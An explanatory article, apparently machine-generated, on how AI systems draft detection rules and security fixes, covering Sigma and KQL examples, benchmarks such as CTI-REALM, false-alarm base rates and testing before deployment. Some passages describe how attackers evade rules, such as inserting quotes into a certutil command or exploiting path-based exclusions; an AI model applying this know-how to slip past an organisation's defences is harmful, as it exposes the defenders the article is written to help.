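# AI-drafted detection rules and security fixes: testing, human approval and rollback

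## Detection rules, security fixes and the path to production

Organisations protect their computer systems partly by watching for attacks and partly by repairing the flaws that attacks exploit. They watch for attacks using detection rules, which are stored queries that search activity records for signs of an attack, and they repair flaws by changing source code. AI systems built on large language models now draft both the rules and the code changes. Each draft then goes through tests, human approval and release before it affects a working system.

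### What a detection rule is

Computers record what happens on them, such as which programs started and under whose account, who logged in, which addresses a machine contacted and which emails arrived. Security teams call these records telemetry. They accumulate too fast for anyone to read, so software checks them instead. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a detection rule as a "standing query", a pattern that the software compares with every record. When a record matches, an alert appears in an analyst's queue. Writing and maintaining these rules is called detection engineering. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents do this work, calls it a cornerstone of defensive security.

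The rule below comes from *Scheduled Task/Job At* (Günal, 2020). It is written in Sigma, an open, vendor-neutral text format for rules that search logs. This version omits some descriptive lines and reorders the rest, which does not affect how the rule works.

```
title: Scheduled Task/Job At
tags:
    - attack.t1053.002
falsepositives:
    - Legitimate administration activities
level: low
logsource:
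    category: process_creation
    product: linux
detection:
    selection:
        Image|endswith:
            - '/at'
            - '/atd'
    condition: selection
```

Everything above `logsource` is for human readers. The title names the behaviour of interest: `at` is a Linux command that schedules a program to run later, and intruders use it to restart their code after they have left. The tag is a reference number in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The `falsepositives` line is a warning that administrators also use `at` for legitimate work. An alert on such work is a false positive. The rule worked as written, but the activity was harmless. How often that happens depends on the site. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* describes two files, `at.allow` and `at.deny`, with which a Linux administrator can limit who may use the command. Where almost nobody may use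 it, the rule will rarely produce an alert. `level: low` sets the alert's severity. The scale runs from informational to critical in the documentation of OpenSearch, an open-source search product that accepts Sigma rules.

The `logsource` lines select the stream of records, here records of programs starting on Linux machines. However, Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024), a guide from an open-source forensics project, says the Sigma documentation never clearly defines what `process_creation` refers to, and more than one kind of log can supply these records.

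The `detection` block defines what the rule matches. `Image` is the path of the program's file, and the two values under it are alternatives, so the rule matches any program whose path ends in `/at` or in `/atd`, the background service that runs the scheduled jobs. The `condition` line sets which blocks must match. This rule has only one block, but a condition can join several with "and", "or" and "not", as the SANS Internet Storm Center explains in an introduction to the format.

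Without the slash in `'/at'`, the rule would also match `cat`, a very common Linux command that prints a file. If a company had 500 servers that each ran `cat` 200 times a day, leaving out the slash would produce 100,000 worthless alerts a day. Even with the slash, the rule misses an intruder who schedules a job with `cron`, a different scheduler, or who first copies `at` to a file with another name.

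Teams often reduce a rule's false alarms with an exclusion, a clause that exempts some known harmless case. These edits can be tiny. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reproduce one from a rule meant to catch programs that read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. A maintainer's only change was to add one file path to an existing list. After that, the rule raised no alert when the program at that path read LSASS memory.

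Before a Sigma rule can run, a converter must translate it into the query language of the product that holds the logs. In Microsoft's KQL (Kusto Query Language), Günal's rule becomes `imProcessCreate | where TargetProcessName endswith "/at" or TargetProcessName endswith "/atd"`. Many teams write KQL directly. The most common rules in Microsoft Sentinel, a product that collects and searches an organisation's logs, are KQL queries that run at set intervals over recent data. According to Microsoft, each raises an alert when the number of results passes a threshold. YARA rules describe files. Each lists strings of text or bytes and a logical expression over them, so a rule can flag any file that contains one of three given strings. Snort and Suricata rules describe network traffic.

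### Rules that alert and rules that block

A Suricata rule begins with an action. The example in *Rules Format*, a chapter of Suricata's manual, starts with `alert` and matches outgoing web requests whose address contains the word "rule". With `alert`, the request goes through and an analyst gets a notice. If the author changes only that word to `drop`, Suricata discards the traffic as well as raising the alert, provided that it runs as a prevention system through which the traffic has to pass. With `reject`, it also sends an error to the sender.

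That one word determines who is affected by a mistake. An over-broad alerting rule wastes analysts' limited time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security operations centre, the team that works through a company's alerts, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 per cent corresponded to real attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that had an ordinary business explanation. Adding another noisy rule makes the real attacks harder to find, but it doesn't stop anyone from working.

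An over-broad blocking rule can disrupt legitimate users. In February 2026, Microsoft updated a rule for suspicious web links in Exchange Online, its hosted email service, to catch more sophisticated phishing, but the rule also quarantined legitimate messages. Microsoft's service notice, *EX1227432* (2026), lists the updated rule as the preliminary root cause and dates the problem from 5 to 12 February, about seven and a half days. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) reported that the fault kept some customers from sending or receiving email.

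The boundary between alerting and blocking rules is less firm in practice than in Suricata's syntax. Sentinel lets a team attach an automatic response to a rule that otherwise only alerts. If that response disables a user's account, the rule becomes a blocking rule. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the query alone how much harm a false positive can do.

### Vulnerabilities, scanners and pull requests

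A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its owner didn't intend to allow. In a classic example, a program pastes text from a search box straight into a database command. A visitor can then read or delete other people's records by typing database code into the box.

Code scanning looks for such flaws by analysing source code, usually without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, runs queries over the code and raises a code-scanning alert for each match. These alerts concern something an attacker might be able to do, whereas an alert from a detection rule concerns something that has happened on a running system. Code-scanning alerts can also be wrong, for instance when another part of the program already makes the input safe.

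A fix is a code change that removes the vulnerability. In the search-box case, the developer would pass the visitor's text to the database as data, so that the database never treats it as a command. Developers rarely make such a change directly in the main copy of a program. They open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared repository (the store that holds the code and its history). It shows each added and deleted line and stays open to tests and comments until someone accepts or closes it. A pull request meant to remove a known vulnerability is called a remediation pull request.

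AI can do more or less of the work in this process. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes two services. Copilot Autofix uses an alert's description and location to suggest one fix, which a person reviews and applies. The newer version, still in preview, gives the alert to an agent, a language model that runs tools in a loop. The agent searches beyond the affected file, writes a fix, checks it (for example, by rerunning CodeQL) and opens the pull request itself.

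### From draft to running system

Suppose an agent has drafted the search-box fix and opened a pull request. Automated checks immediately build the program, run the project's existing tests to see whether the change broke anything, and often repeat the scan that raised the alert. If a check fails, the draft goes back to the agent or to a developer. If they all pass, a reviewer reads the changed lines, may ask for revisions, and approves or rejects the fix.

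Once a change is approved, it can be merged into the main copy of the code. Deployment then puts the new version on the systems people use, often on a few of them first. This can happen minutes or months after the merge. Until deployment, the old version is still running and still vulnerable, even though the repository shows the problem as solved. The delay is riskier in open-source projects, because an attacker can read the merged fix and work out what was wrong with the version everyone still runs.

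Detection rules can take the same path when a team keeps them as code. *AI Detection Engineering*, an article by Panther, which sells software for this purpose, describes a setup with rules written in Python or a text format such as YAML, automated tests for each rule, a version history in Git, and a pipeline that automatically deploys the rules that pass. Panther recommends that a human approve the pull request before deployment, though an AI system may write, test and submit the rule.

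Many detection rules are never stored in a repository. In Sentinel, an analyst can create a rule with a built-in wizard, and exporting it to a file to manage it as code is optional. Without a pull request, there may be no diff to review and no earlier version to restore.

SigmaHQ, the Sigma project's repository, is the largest public collection of detection rules, with more than 3,000. Anyone can contribute through a pull request, but merging a rule does not deploy it. Each organisation has to choose rules, convert them and install them in its own product, where the field names and normal background activity may differ from anything the rule's author saw. Commercial vendors also draw on such collections, so it matters how carefully the project checks what it merges. In *Credible Threat Detection?*, Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) found evidence of informal evaluation, inexperienced contributors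 and steady correction of false positives after users complained. They recommend more systematic and automated checks.

Rules also keep changing after release. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the histories of 4,204 Sigma rules and 2,655 from Splunk, another maker of log-search software. In each collection, about 56 per cent of rules had at least one change to their detection logic, not just to their description or formatting. Among those rules, the median time to the first such change was 60 days for Sigma and 148 for Splunk. An approval therefore covers only one version of a rule, and most rules will be revised after it.

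### What AI drafting adds to older automation

Automated pull requests predate language models. Most programs rely on packages that other people maintain, and a file in the repository records which version of each package the program uses. A dependency-update bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, checks for new releases and opens a pull request that raises the version number in that file. If a release closes a security hole, the package's maintainers wrote the fix, not the bot, and what remains is to check whether the program still works with the new version.

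Fixed-template tools edit the program's own code. They find a known bad pattern, such as a call to an obsolete encryption function, and replace it with code that an engineer wrote in advance. The same input always gives the same output, so careful review of one template covers each place the tool applies it, except in the occasional case that the template's author did not foresee.

A language model writes a new fix for each alert, so it can attempt to repair flaws that have no template, including ones that require changes to several files. However, one correct draft is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Two fixes for the same kind of flaw in the same repository may take different approaches, and one of them may be wrong. Some teams limit what the model writes. Panther describes a detection-rule tool in which the model decides what to detect and a deterministic converter writes the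 query in the target language, because models that translate directly tend to invent query structure.

Teams accept the extra checking because they have more rules and fixes to write than people to write them. Panther describes a week when a new attack method appears on Monday and a tested rule is ready by Friday, but by then twelve more methods have appeared and last month's backlog is still open. The company has a product to sell, so its example is more useful for understanding the motive than for measuring the workload. Developers have a similar problem, since one scan of a large codebase can list hundreds of flaws, and each needs someone who understands the surrounding code.

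### How bad rules and bad fixes differ

A bad detection rule can flood analysts with alerts or miss attacks, and a bad security fix can break the product or leave the vulnerability open. Teams notice a flood of alerts within hours, and usually a broken product too, because tests fail or customers complain. Missed attacks and open vulnerabilities are harder to notice. A rule that misses an attack produces no alerts, just as a working rule does when there is no attack. An incomplete fix can be worse than none, because the team closes the alert and stops looking.

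Alerting rules and security fixes differ more in what happens when they are withdrawn. A team that switches off a noisy new alerting rule goes back to the coverage it had the day before, and no customer notices. Withdrawing a fix because it broke the product also brings back the vulnerability, possibly after the pull request has made its location public. Blocking rules fall between the two. They can interrupt people's work as badly as a broken release, and withdrawing one lets through whatever it was rightly stopping.

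## How an AI system drafts a detection rule

A threat report describes an attack in ordinary sentences, but a detection rule needs the name of a log, the names of fields in that log and the values to look for. To turn the report into a rule, an AI agent reads it, identifies the attacker's technique, finds a log that records that technique and inspects the log's fields. It then writes a query, runs it on stored data and revises it based on the results. The agent repeats this process until it judges the query good enough, then outputs the rule.

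Chakraborty and colleagues show one such run in an appendix to CTI-REALM. The task was to detect shell commands piped to `at`, the Linux scheduler that Günal's rule covers. A shell is the program that carries out typed commands, and the pipe sign, `|`, sends one command's output to the next. For example, `echo /tmp/x | at now + 3 minutes` schedules the program `/tmp/x` to run in three minutes.

### The loop at work

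The agent in this run used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It first looked up the technique's number in MITRE ATT&CK, T1053, and listed the available reports and logs. The first reports it opened were about the `cron` scheduler, not `at`. It searched again and found an Elastic Security Labs report on `at`, then found Günal's rule in a database of existing Sigma rules.

The agent chose the log `DeviceProcessEvents`, a table in which Microsoft's endpoint security software records each program that starts. It looked up the table's columns and sampled some rows before writing a query. This matters because a query with a wrong column name finds nothing. The researchers advised a weaker model to check column names first when a query returns no rows.

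The appendix prints only the agent's final query, so a made-up log has to show how a first draft can go wrong. Each line gives a program's file and the command line that started it:

```
1   /usr/bin/sh   sh -c "echo /tmp/x | at now + 3 minutes"
2   /usr/bin/at   at now + 3 minutes
3   /usr/bin/at   at -f /opt/backup.sh 22:00
```

Records 1 and 2 come from an intruder's malware, which started a shell to run the piped command. The shell's record contains the whole line, but the record for `at` contains only the `at` part because the shell handles the pipe. Record 3 comes from an administrator scheduling a backup for 10 p.m.

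A plausible first draft copies the logic of Günal's rule:

```
DeviceProcessEvents
| where FolderPath endswith "/at"
```

It returns records 2 and 3. The query has found the intruder's job, but it has also found the backup, and the task was to detect piped commands only. Seeing the backup in the results, the agent could revise the query to look for a pipe sign followed by `at` and a time:

```
DeviceProcessEvents
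| where ProcessCommandLine matches regex
    @"\|\s*at\s+(now|noon|midnight|\d{1,2}:\d{2})"
```

This returns only record 1, but it now depends on the shell's record. If the intruder types the same line into a shell that is already open, Linux starts `at` but no new shell, so the pipe sign never appears in the process-start log. The query also misses `at 4pm`, because it only accepts clock times with a colon.

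Opus 4.6's actual query included the narrower condition but joined it with "or" to the first draft's condition, `FolderPath endswith "/at"`, so any run of `at` matches. On the made-up log, the query returns all three records. An analyst might prefer the broad version where almost nobody uses `at`, but it isn't what the task asked for.

The agent also had to submit a Sigma rule, which has a different problem. The rule matches a record only if the program's path ends in `/at` and the command line contains `| at `, `at -f` or `-c at`. In the made-up log, only record 3, the harmless backup, meets both conditions. The benchmark's answer key pairs the same two fields, so the benchmark's logs may store the whole piped line with `at`. On a system that records only each program's own arguments, the rule would miss the piped job.

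The agent's last step was to check the format of its output. The format was fine, and a format check can't catch either problem.

### CTI-REALM's tasks and scores

CTI-REALM has 50 tasks of this kind. Chakraborty and colleagues selected 37 public threat reports and detection references, carried out the attacks on isolated systems in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and collected the logs. The environment holds 12 log sources, each with one to three days of records in which the attacks sit among harmless activity. The agent can send and receive at most 70 messages per task and must submit both a Sigma rule and a KQL query. Its reward for each task lies between 0 and 1 and combines five weighted checkpoints:

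| Checkpoint | Weight | Scoring method | Score in the `at` run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a relevant report | 0.125 | Grade from a second model | 0.112 |
| Naming the ATT&CK techniques | 0.075 | Overlap with the answer key | 0.075 |
| Finding the right logs | 0.100 | Overlap with the answer key | 0.100 |
| Testing queries | 0.050 | Full marks for two successful queries | 0.050 |
| Quality of the finished rule | 0.650 | F1 for the KQL query, grade from a second model for the Sigma rule | 0.265 |

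Overlap is the number of items that appear in both the agent's list and the answer key, divided by the number that appear in either. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a query returns wrong records or misses right ones. The KQL query in the `at` run had an F1 of 0.35. GPT-5-Mini, the grading model, reads the Sigma rule without running it and gave it 0.61. The paper gives the run's total reward as 0.552, although the five scores add up to 0.602.

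An agent can earn up to 0.35 of the reward for the work that leads up to the rule and up to 0.65 for the finished rule. The paper's best result, 0.637 for Opus 4.6, therefore does not mean that the model's rules caught 64 per cent of the attacks. On average, Opus 4.6 earned 0.266 for the earlier work and 0.372 for the finished rule, or 57 per cent of the points available for the rule. Part of the score for the finished rule depends on the grading model's judgement. In the benchmark's documentation, Chakraborty and colleagues compare the model's grades with human ones on 20 tasks. The correlation was 0.87 for the quality of Sigma rules but only 0.48 for the choice of reports.

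The researchers tested 16 configurations, several of them the same model with different reasoning limits. Opus 4.5 came second at 0.624, and OpenAI's o4-mini came last at 0.360. The order at the top is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 0.562 to 0.712, includes Opus 4.5's score, and Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM Transparency Document* gives Opus 4.5 a score of 0.590 in an earlier round of tests.

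Models differed most in how often they tested their queries. Opus 4.5 ran at least two successful queries in 92 per cent of tasks, while GPT-4.1 did so in 2 per cent. Testing alone doesn't explain the ranking, because GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting did so in only 38 per cent and still came fourth.

The average reward across all models was 0.585 on Linux tasks, 0.517 on Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many machines) and 0.282 on cloud tasks. A Linux attack may consist of one command in one log. In one cloud task, the rule must link separate events to detect an administrator creating a restricted group and then adding users to it. The benchmark has only eight cloud tasks, and the researchers rated all of them hard, so the results don't show whether the models would also score low on easy cloud attacks.

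Removing the tools for finding and opening threat reports affected the finished rules less than the drop in total reward suggests. When Chakraborty and colleagues had five of the stronger models repeat 25 tasks without these tools, rewards fell by between 0.077 and 0.150. But an agent that cannot open a report automatically scores zero on the first checkpoint. Opus 4.5 normally earns about 0.114 there, so that zero accounts for roughly three quarters of its 0.150 drop. Scores for the finished rule fell by between 0.01 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the overall drop to worse rules, but their figures don't support this. The reports may have made so little difference because the task description often names the behaviour to detect, as it did for `at`.

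GPT-5-Mini, a weaker model, also did better when it could read human-written notes on the workflow, the tools and common query patterns. Its reward rose from 0.371 to 0.432, closing a third of the gap to GPT-5 at medium reasoning. The notes made it better at naming attack techniques, but it did not test its queries more often.

Newer models have scored higher. In an updated post on Microsoft's security blog, Chakraborty and colleagues give a top score of 0.685 and say they have tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but they don't say which model got that score. *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*, published by the Japanese company Sakana AI in July 2026, reports 72.1 per cent for a system that coordinates several AI agents behind one interface. Sakana calls this a success rate, but CTI-REALM has no such measure, so the figure is presumably a reward of 0.721. According to AgentPedia,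 a site of guides to AI agents, Sakana's launch chart shows 68.5 for Mythos Preview and 67.3 for GPT-5.5. AgentPedia also notes that Sakana did not publish its tools, number of trials or computing budget. Any of these could explain the 3.6-point lead over Mythos Preview.

### One-shot prompting, templates and intermediate descriptions

CTI-REALM tests different models with the same agent design, while other studies vary the design. The simplest option is to give a model the report and ask for rules, without an agent loop. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o this way as a baseline. Given five reports on APT41, a hacking group, the model wrote about six rules per report, and 97 per cent of them converted into working query syntax. But the rules covered only 17.6 per cent of the indicators in the reports (specific traces such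 as the address of an attacker's server) and 20.2 per cent of the techniques. Rules from different reports also tended to look alike.

*Sigma-Hunter* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which several general-purpose models wrote well-formed Sigma rules with weak detection logic. To address this, the researchers turned 3,635 open-source rules into 7,663 training examples and trained two models further on them. One, with 7 billion parameters, was competitive with larger general-purpose models. It is small enough to run locally, which suits teams whose networks have no outside connection.

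AutoSigma, a system that Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues built, uses an unmodified language model but prepares more material for it. It first extracts the attackers, tools and vulnerabilities named in a report, and looks up further details in MITRE ATT&CK and a public vulnerability database. A language model then splits the attack into single steps, because one rule can rarely cover a whole intrusion. For each step, AutoSigma searches the public Sigma collection for the rule closest in meaning and uses it as a template. One model adapts the template and a second criticises the result, for up to five rounds.

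A template limits what the model can get wrong. For the `at` task, the closest match would probably be Günal's rule, which already has a suitable log source and field name. But that rule is too broad for this task, so the model would still have to add the condition about the pipe.

On the APT41 reports, AutoSigma wrote about 25 rules per report. All of them converted into queries, compared with between 81 and 93 per cent of the rules for each report without the criticism step. The rules covered 95.6 per cent of the indicators and 91.2 per cent of the techniques. AutoSigma used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the baseline's, so the improvement over the baseline must come from the design. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues also tested AutoSigma on 20 blog posts about cloud security for which people had already written rules. It reproduced the detection logic of 83 per cent of those rules, compared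 with 74 per cent for LLMCloudHunter, an earlier system.

These figures show that the rules are well formed and reflect the reports, but not how often the rules would match harmless activity. High coverage of indicators also has a drawback, since a rule that looks for one server address stops working when the attacker changes servers. Because AutoSigma adds outside information, its rules covered seven or eight techniques per report that the report did not mention. The paper counts these as a gain. Some may be useful, but a team would have to review and maintain rules for things that this attacker may never have done.

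*From Texts to Rules* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGMERGE, a system that adds an intermediate step between the report and the rule. SIGMERGE first extracts attack techniques and shell commands from the report. A model then writes a description of what the attacker is doing, and the system checks that description before retrieving related material and generating the Sigma rule. In the `at` example, the raw command contains details that will differ in the next attack, such as the name `/tmp/x` and the delay of three minutes. A description like "pipes a command to the scheduler for delayed execution" keeps only the behavior worth detecting.

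The researchers compared SIGMERGE with 16 baselines and 13 language models, and ran ten case studies on real security systems. They also submitted four new rules to the official Sigma repository, and all four were accepted. The acceptances are useful evidence because people outside the project reviewed the rules. But four rules is a small sample, presumably of the system's better output, and Virkud, Wang and Bates found that the repository's evaluation of new rules was partly informal.

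### Feedback from harmless traffic

Threat reports can take days or weeks to appear, and because they come from outside, an attacker could have tampered with them. Some systems instead start from the attack itself. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) uses a deterministic program to generate rules from the findings of simulated attacks, so the same finding always produces the same rule. *RULEAUTOPILOT* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses a language model to write Suricata rules from recordings of malware's network traffic.

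Most of the traffic in such a recording is ordinary background activity, such as update checks and clock synchronisation. RuleAutoPilot therefore compares each connection with patterns from 981 harmless programs and removes the ones that match. This takes out 88.8 per cent of the background connections and loses 2 per cent of the relevant ones. The model writes rules from what remains, and each rule then faces three checks:

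1. Suricata must be able to load it.
2. It must match when the system replays the malware's traffic.
3. It must not match when the system replays harmless traffic.

If a rule fails the third check, the model receives the harmless connections the rule wrongly matched and the malware connections it correctly matched. The model can then look for a feature that separates the two. Suppose a rule matches any request for a file called `update.bin`, and the harmless traffic includes a printer driver that requests a file with the same name. The model might add the malware's server name as a second condition. If three attempts fail, the system discards the rule. Across all three checks, RuleAutoPilot tried to repair 247 rules and succeeded with 124.

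Ur Rehman and colleagues tested the system on 1,296 malware recordings. They scored it by comparing the connections its rules flagged with those flagged by Emerging Threats Open, a free set of expert-written Suricata rules. With all three checks, F1 rose from 0.443 to 0.539. Almost all of the gain came from replaying the malware, which exposed rules that never matched anything. Replaying harmless traffic barely changed F1, but it cut the share of harmless recordings that triggered an alert from 0.128 to 0.006 per cent.

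The checks also help explain why a specialised system can beat a general one that uses the same model. On a sample of 200 recordings, RuleAutoPilot with Claude Opus 5 had an F1 of 0.656, against 0.623 for Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, with the same model. Claude Code found more of the relevant connections, but its rules flagged 11 times as many connections as the expert rules did, while RuleAutoPilot's flagged 1.5 times as many. Both systems' rules had gone through a check against harmless traffic, so a rule that passes such a check can still flag far more connections than an expert rule would.

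RuleAutoPilot still fails often. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model that a company can run on its own machines, it produced either no valid rule or rules that missed every relevant connection for 306 of the 1,296 recordings. Encryption makes the task harder because it hides the content of the traffic. F1 was 0.614 on mostly unencrypted recordings and 0.355 on mostly encrypted ones.

Every malware recording in the test had already triggered at least one expert rule, so the results are weak evidence about malware that experts have not yet covered. The harmless recordings came from running ordinary programs in a test environment. They lack some of the traffic found on a company's own network, such as that of an in-house tool that contacts a server every few seconds, much as some malware does.

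## How to tell whether a drafted rule works

A detection rule can work in one sense and fail in another. Five properties matter, and passing a test for one of them is weak evidence about the rest:

1. The rule parses, meaning that the product that runs it accepts its syntax.
2. Every field it names exists in the records it searches.
3. It fires on the attack that its author had in mind.
4. It stays quiet on harmless activity.
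5. It survives small changes by the attacker.

Software can check a rule's syntax in seconds without any logs. Testing whether the rule still works after an attacker makes changes is much harder, since nobody can list everything an attacker might try.

### Valid syntax, weak logic

Language models still make many syntax errors, but a tool can usually catch and repair them. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 open-weight models write Snort rules for vulnerabilities in six network scenarios. Snort accepted 1,863 of the 2,871 outputs that looked like rules, or 65 per cent. In one scenario, 55 per cent of the valid rules became valid only after the model received an error message and tried again. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced no valid rules.

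A repaired rule can still have the wrong logic. *Sigma-Hunter* scored eight models on 188 rules that the researchers had kept out of its training data. One task was to detect curl, a download program, reading a local file through an address that starts with `file:///`. The rule must check both that the program is curl and that the command line contains `file:///`. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote only the second condition, although the prompt included hints from the original rule. Its version would also match a web browser opened with the address of a saved page. It scored 10 out of 10 for both syntax and choice of fields, but 4 for selectivity, which measures how well a rule matches only its target.

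The averages show the same gap. Meta's Llama 4 scored 9.09 for syntax and 6.98 for detection logic, while one of the two specially trained models scored 8.17 for syntax and 8.01 for logic. The researchers conclude that valid syntax is a weak proxy for quality. However, the logic scores are uncertain because gpt-oss-20b, one of the models under test, assigned them by reading the rules, without running them on any logs.

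### Fields that don't exist

*Schrödinger’s Detection* (Rajendran, 2026) describes a Sigma rule that ran in production for nine months without raising an alert. It was meant to catch people giving themselves extra permissions in AWS, Amazon's cloud service. But one of its conditions used a field that doesn't exist in CloudTrail, AWS's log of actions in an account, so no record could match, and nothing in the system marked the rule as broken.

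A made-up example shows how easily this can happen:

```
eventName: AttachUserPolicy
requestParameters.policyName: AdministratorAccess
```

AWS records an `AttachUserPolicy` event when someone attaches a ready-made set of permissions to a user. The event identifies that set in the `policyArn` field. The `policyName` field belongs to a related event, `PutUserPolicy`. A rule that looks for an `AttachUserPolicy` event with a particular `policyName` is valid and looks reasonable, but it never matches. Many log-search products treat a missing field as a non-match and give no error. If the wrong field is in an exclusion, the exclusion never applies, and the rule raises alerts that its author meant to prevent.

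To catch this error, a check must compare each field with the fields that belong to that specific event. A list of all CloudTrail fields wouldn't be enough, because `policyName` is on it. Rajendran, a detection engineer at Meta, announced a database of more than 400 CloudTrail record formats together with sigma-lens, an open-source program that checks rules for defects.

He ran sigma-lens on more than 2,000 cloud rules from the two largest public collections, run by SigmaHQ and Elastic, a maker of log-search software. One in three had what he calls significant defects. Some referred to fields that don't exist, and some had logic that missed 80 per cent of realistic variants of the attack. He also reports invented fields in AI-generated rules.

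The one-in-three figure needs some caution because the talk's abstract doesn't define "significant". Conference Intel's *Schrödinger's Detection* (2026), an AI-written review of the talk, counts eight verified finds among 3,000 rules and calls this thin evidence. If that count is right, most of the defects are warnings from a program, and nobody has yet shown that the flagged rules fail in use.

Even a much lower defect rate would affect AI drafting, because systems such as Sigma-Hunter and AutoSigma build on public rules. A new rule can inherit an old rule's mistake and still score well for resembling it. Rules can also get worse as people copy and edit them. Virkud and colleagues found that rules that had moved between Sigma and commercial products had diverged. They also saw individual cases where community edits to a commercial rule may have made it easier to evade.

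### Rules that never fire

A rule with valid syntax and real fields can still check the wrong place for an attack. Experts who reviewed rules for Di Filippo and colleagues found one that monitored port 22 for attacks on JumpServer, a remote-access program that uses port 2222. Another rule's message described an SSH password-guessing attack, but its logic checked for SMB, Windows' file-sharing protocol.

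Comparing a rule's text with the threat report is a poor way to find such errors. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues included a text-similarity score in their evaluation of AutoSigma. A rule with port 22 instead of 2222 would score almost as well as the correct rule, yet it would miss every attack on port 2222, the default.

A rule can also stop working after release without anyone noticing, for instance when a log format changes. fwd:cloudsec's *Lessons From Building a Cloud Attack Simulation Program* (2026), the abstract of a talk by an engineer at the data-streaming company Confluent, describes one way to detect this. The engineer's team ran harmless versions of attacks and checked whether the matching alerts appeared. They extended Threatest, an open-source tool for this purpose, to cover their own attack techniques and log-search product.

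A lack of alerts is more informative when a rule should occasionally match legitimate work. Suppose administrators do something that should trigger a rule about once a month, at random times. If the rule works, the chance of nine months without an alert is e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000, so the team should suspect that the rule is broken. If a rule matches only a rare attack, months without an alert reveal little about whether it works, and a simulated attack is the only quick way to test it.

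### Base rates and false alarms

Whether a rule is quiet enough depends on how many events it searches. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, and one of them belongs to a real attack. A new rule catches it and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events:

```
false alerts per day = 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100
precision            = 1 / (1 + 100)          ≈ 1 per cent
```

Precision is the share of a rule's alerts that concern real attacks. Here, an analyst has to examine about 100 false alerts for each real one. At five minutes per alert, that takes more than eight hours. With 200 such rules, the company would get about 20,000 false alerts a day. That is nearly as many as the total number of alerts that the operations centre cited by Dhananjeyan and Kumaran received on its quietest days. To reach a precision of 50 per cent, the rule could wrongly flag only 1 event in 10 million.

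A false-positive rate that sounds low can still make a rule useless in practice. *GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) reports that an AI system for writing network rules cut the rate from 8.5 to 2.3 per cent. If that lower rate held across 10 million harmless events a day, the rules would produce 230,000 false alerts daily. The same rules could look precise in a test set where much of the traffic is malicious.

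New rules can also make the ranking of existing alerts worse. In *Context-Aware SIEM Rule Generation with LLMs*, Schafhauzer, Kapelinski and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write extra rules for Wazuh, an open-source monitoring product. They gave the model a short profile of a made-up university-style organisation and a list of existing rules. They then replayed 1,000 login records from two real university servers and compared the resulting severity levels with their own labels.

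Fifteen of the records had been labelled high severity. Wazuh's standard rules marked 13 records as high, and 12 of those were correct. With the AI-written rules added, Wazuh marked 59 as high, and again 12 were correct. Precision for high-severity alerts fell from 92 to 20 per cent, and Wazuh found no more serious events than before.

The profile given to the model described location as the strongest signal, but also said that a real effect mattered more than a failed attempt. The model gave most weight to location, and most of its rules for outside addresses assigned high or critical severity whether or not the login succeeded. On a server open to the internet, failed logins from outside are constant and routine.

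The rules also didn't silence the low-severity alerts that Wazuh was already raising for 270 routine records. That would have required rules with severity zero, and the model wrote none. It hadn't been asked to, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could.

### Small changes by the attacker

An attacker can often keep the effect of a command while changing its text. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) lists five ways to do this to a Windows command line: insert characters that the program ignores, substitute equivalent ones, omit unnecessary ones, reorder the arguments or encode them differently. Simple changes like these evaded widely used Sigma rules. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, they evaded nearly half of the tested rules in a live company network.

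Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reproduce a Sigma rule that detects the Windows program `certutil.exe` encoding a file, a step that can help disguise stolen data. The rule still works if an attacker renames the file, because it also checks the original name stored inside it. It catches `/encode`, which Windows programs often treat as equivalent to `-encode`, by using a Sigma modifier that matches either the dash or the slash. A rule that looked only for a file called `certutil.exe` and the text `-encode` would miss both changes. But an attacker could still evade the actual rule by inserting a pair of double quotes, as in `-en""code`, because the command would no longer contain the text `-encode`.

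A team can automate some of these tests by generating variants of an attack and checking whether the rule still fires. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) does this for attacks on software vulnerabilities, using 11 transformations such as adding junk parameters to a web request, reordering its parameters and writing a command with its full path. Passing all 11 shows only that those changes don't evade the rule.

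Using exclusions to reduce a rule's alerts can make the rule easier to evade, because many exclusions rely on something an attacker controls. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined exclusions in the Sigma collection that exempt a program by its file path. An ordinary user could satisfy 64.1 per cent of them by choosing a suitable file name for a program. Another 33.0 per cent named protected locations, where an attacker would need higher privileges to write a file. A drafting agent that keeps adding exclusions until its tests show no false alarms may therefore give attackers a way around its rule.

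### What a backtest can and cannot show

A backtest runs a new rule over stored telemetry. The team can use the results to estimate how many alerts the rule would raise each day and to see examples of harmless activity that would trigger the rule. If the logs contain a known attack, the backtest also shows whether the rule would have caught it.

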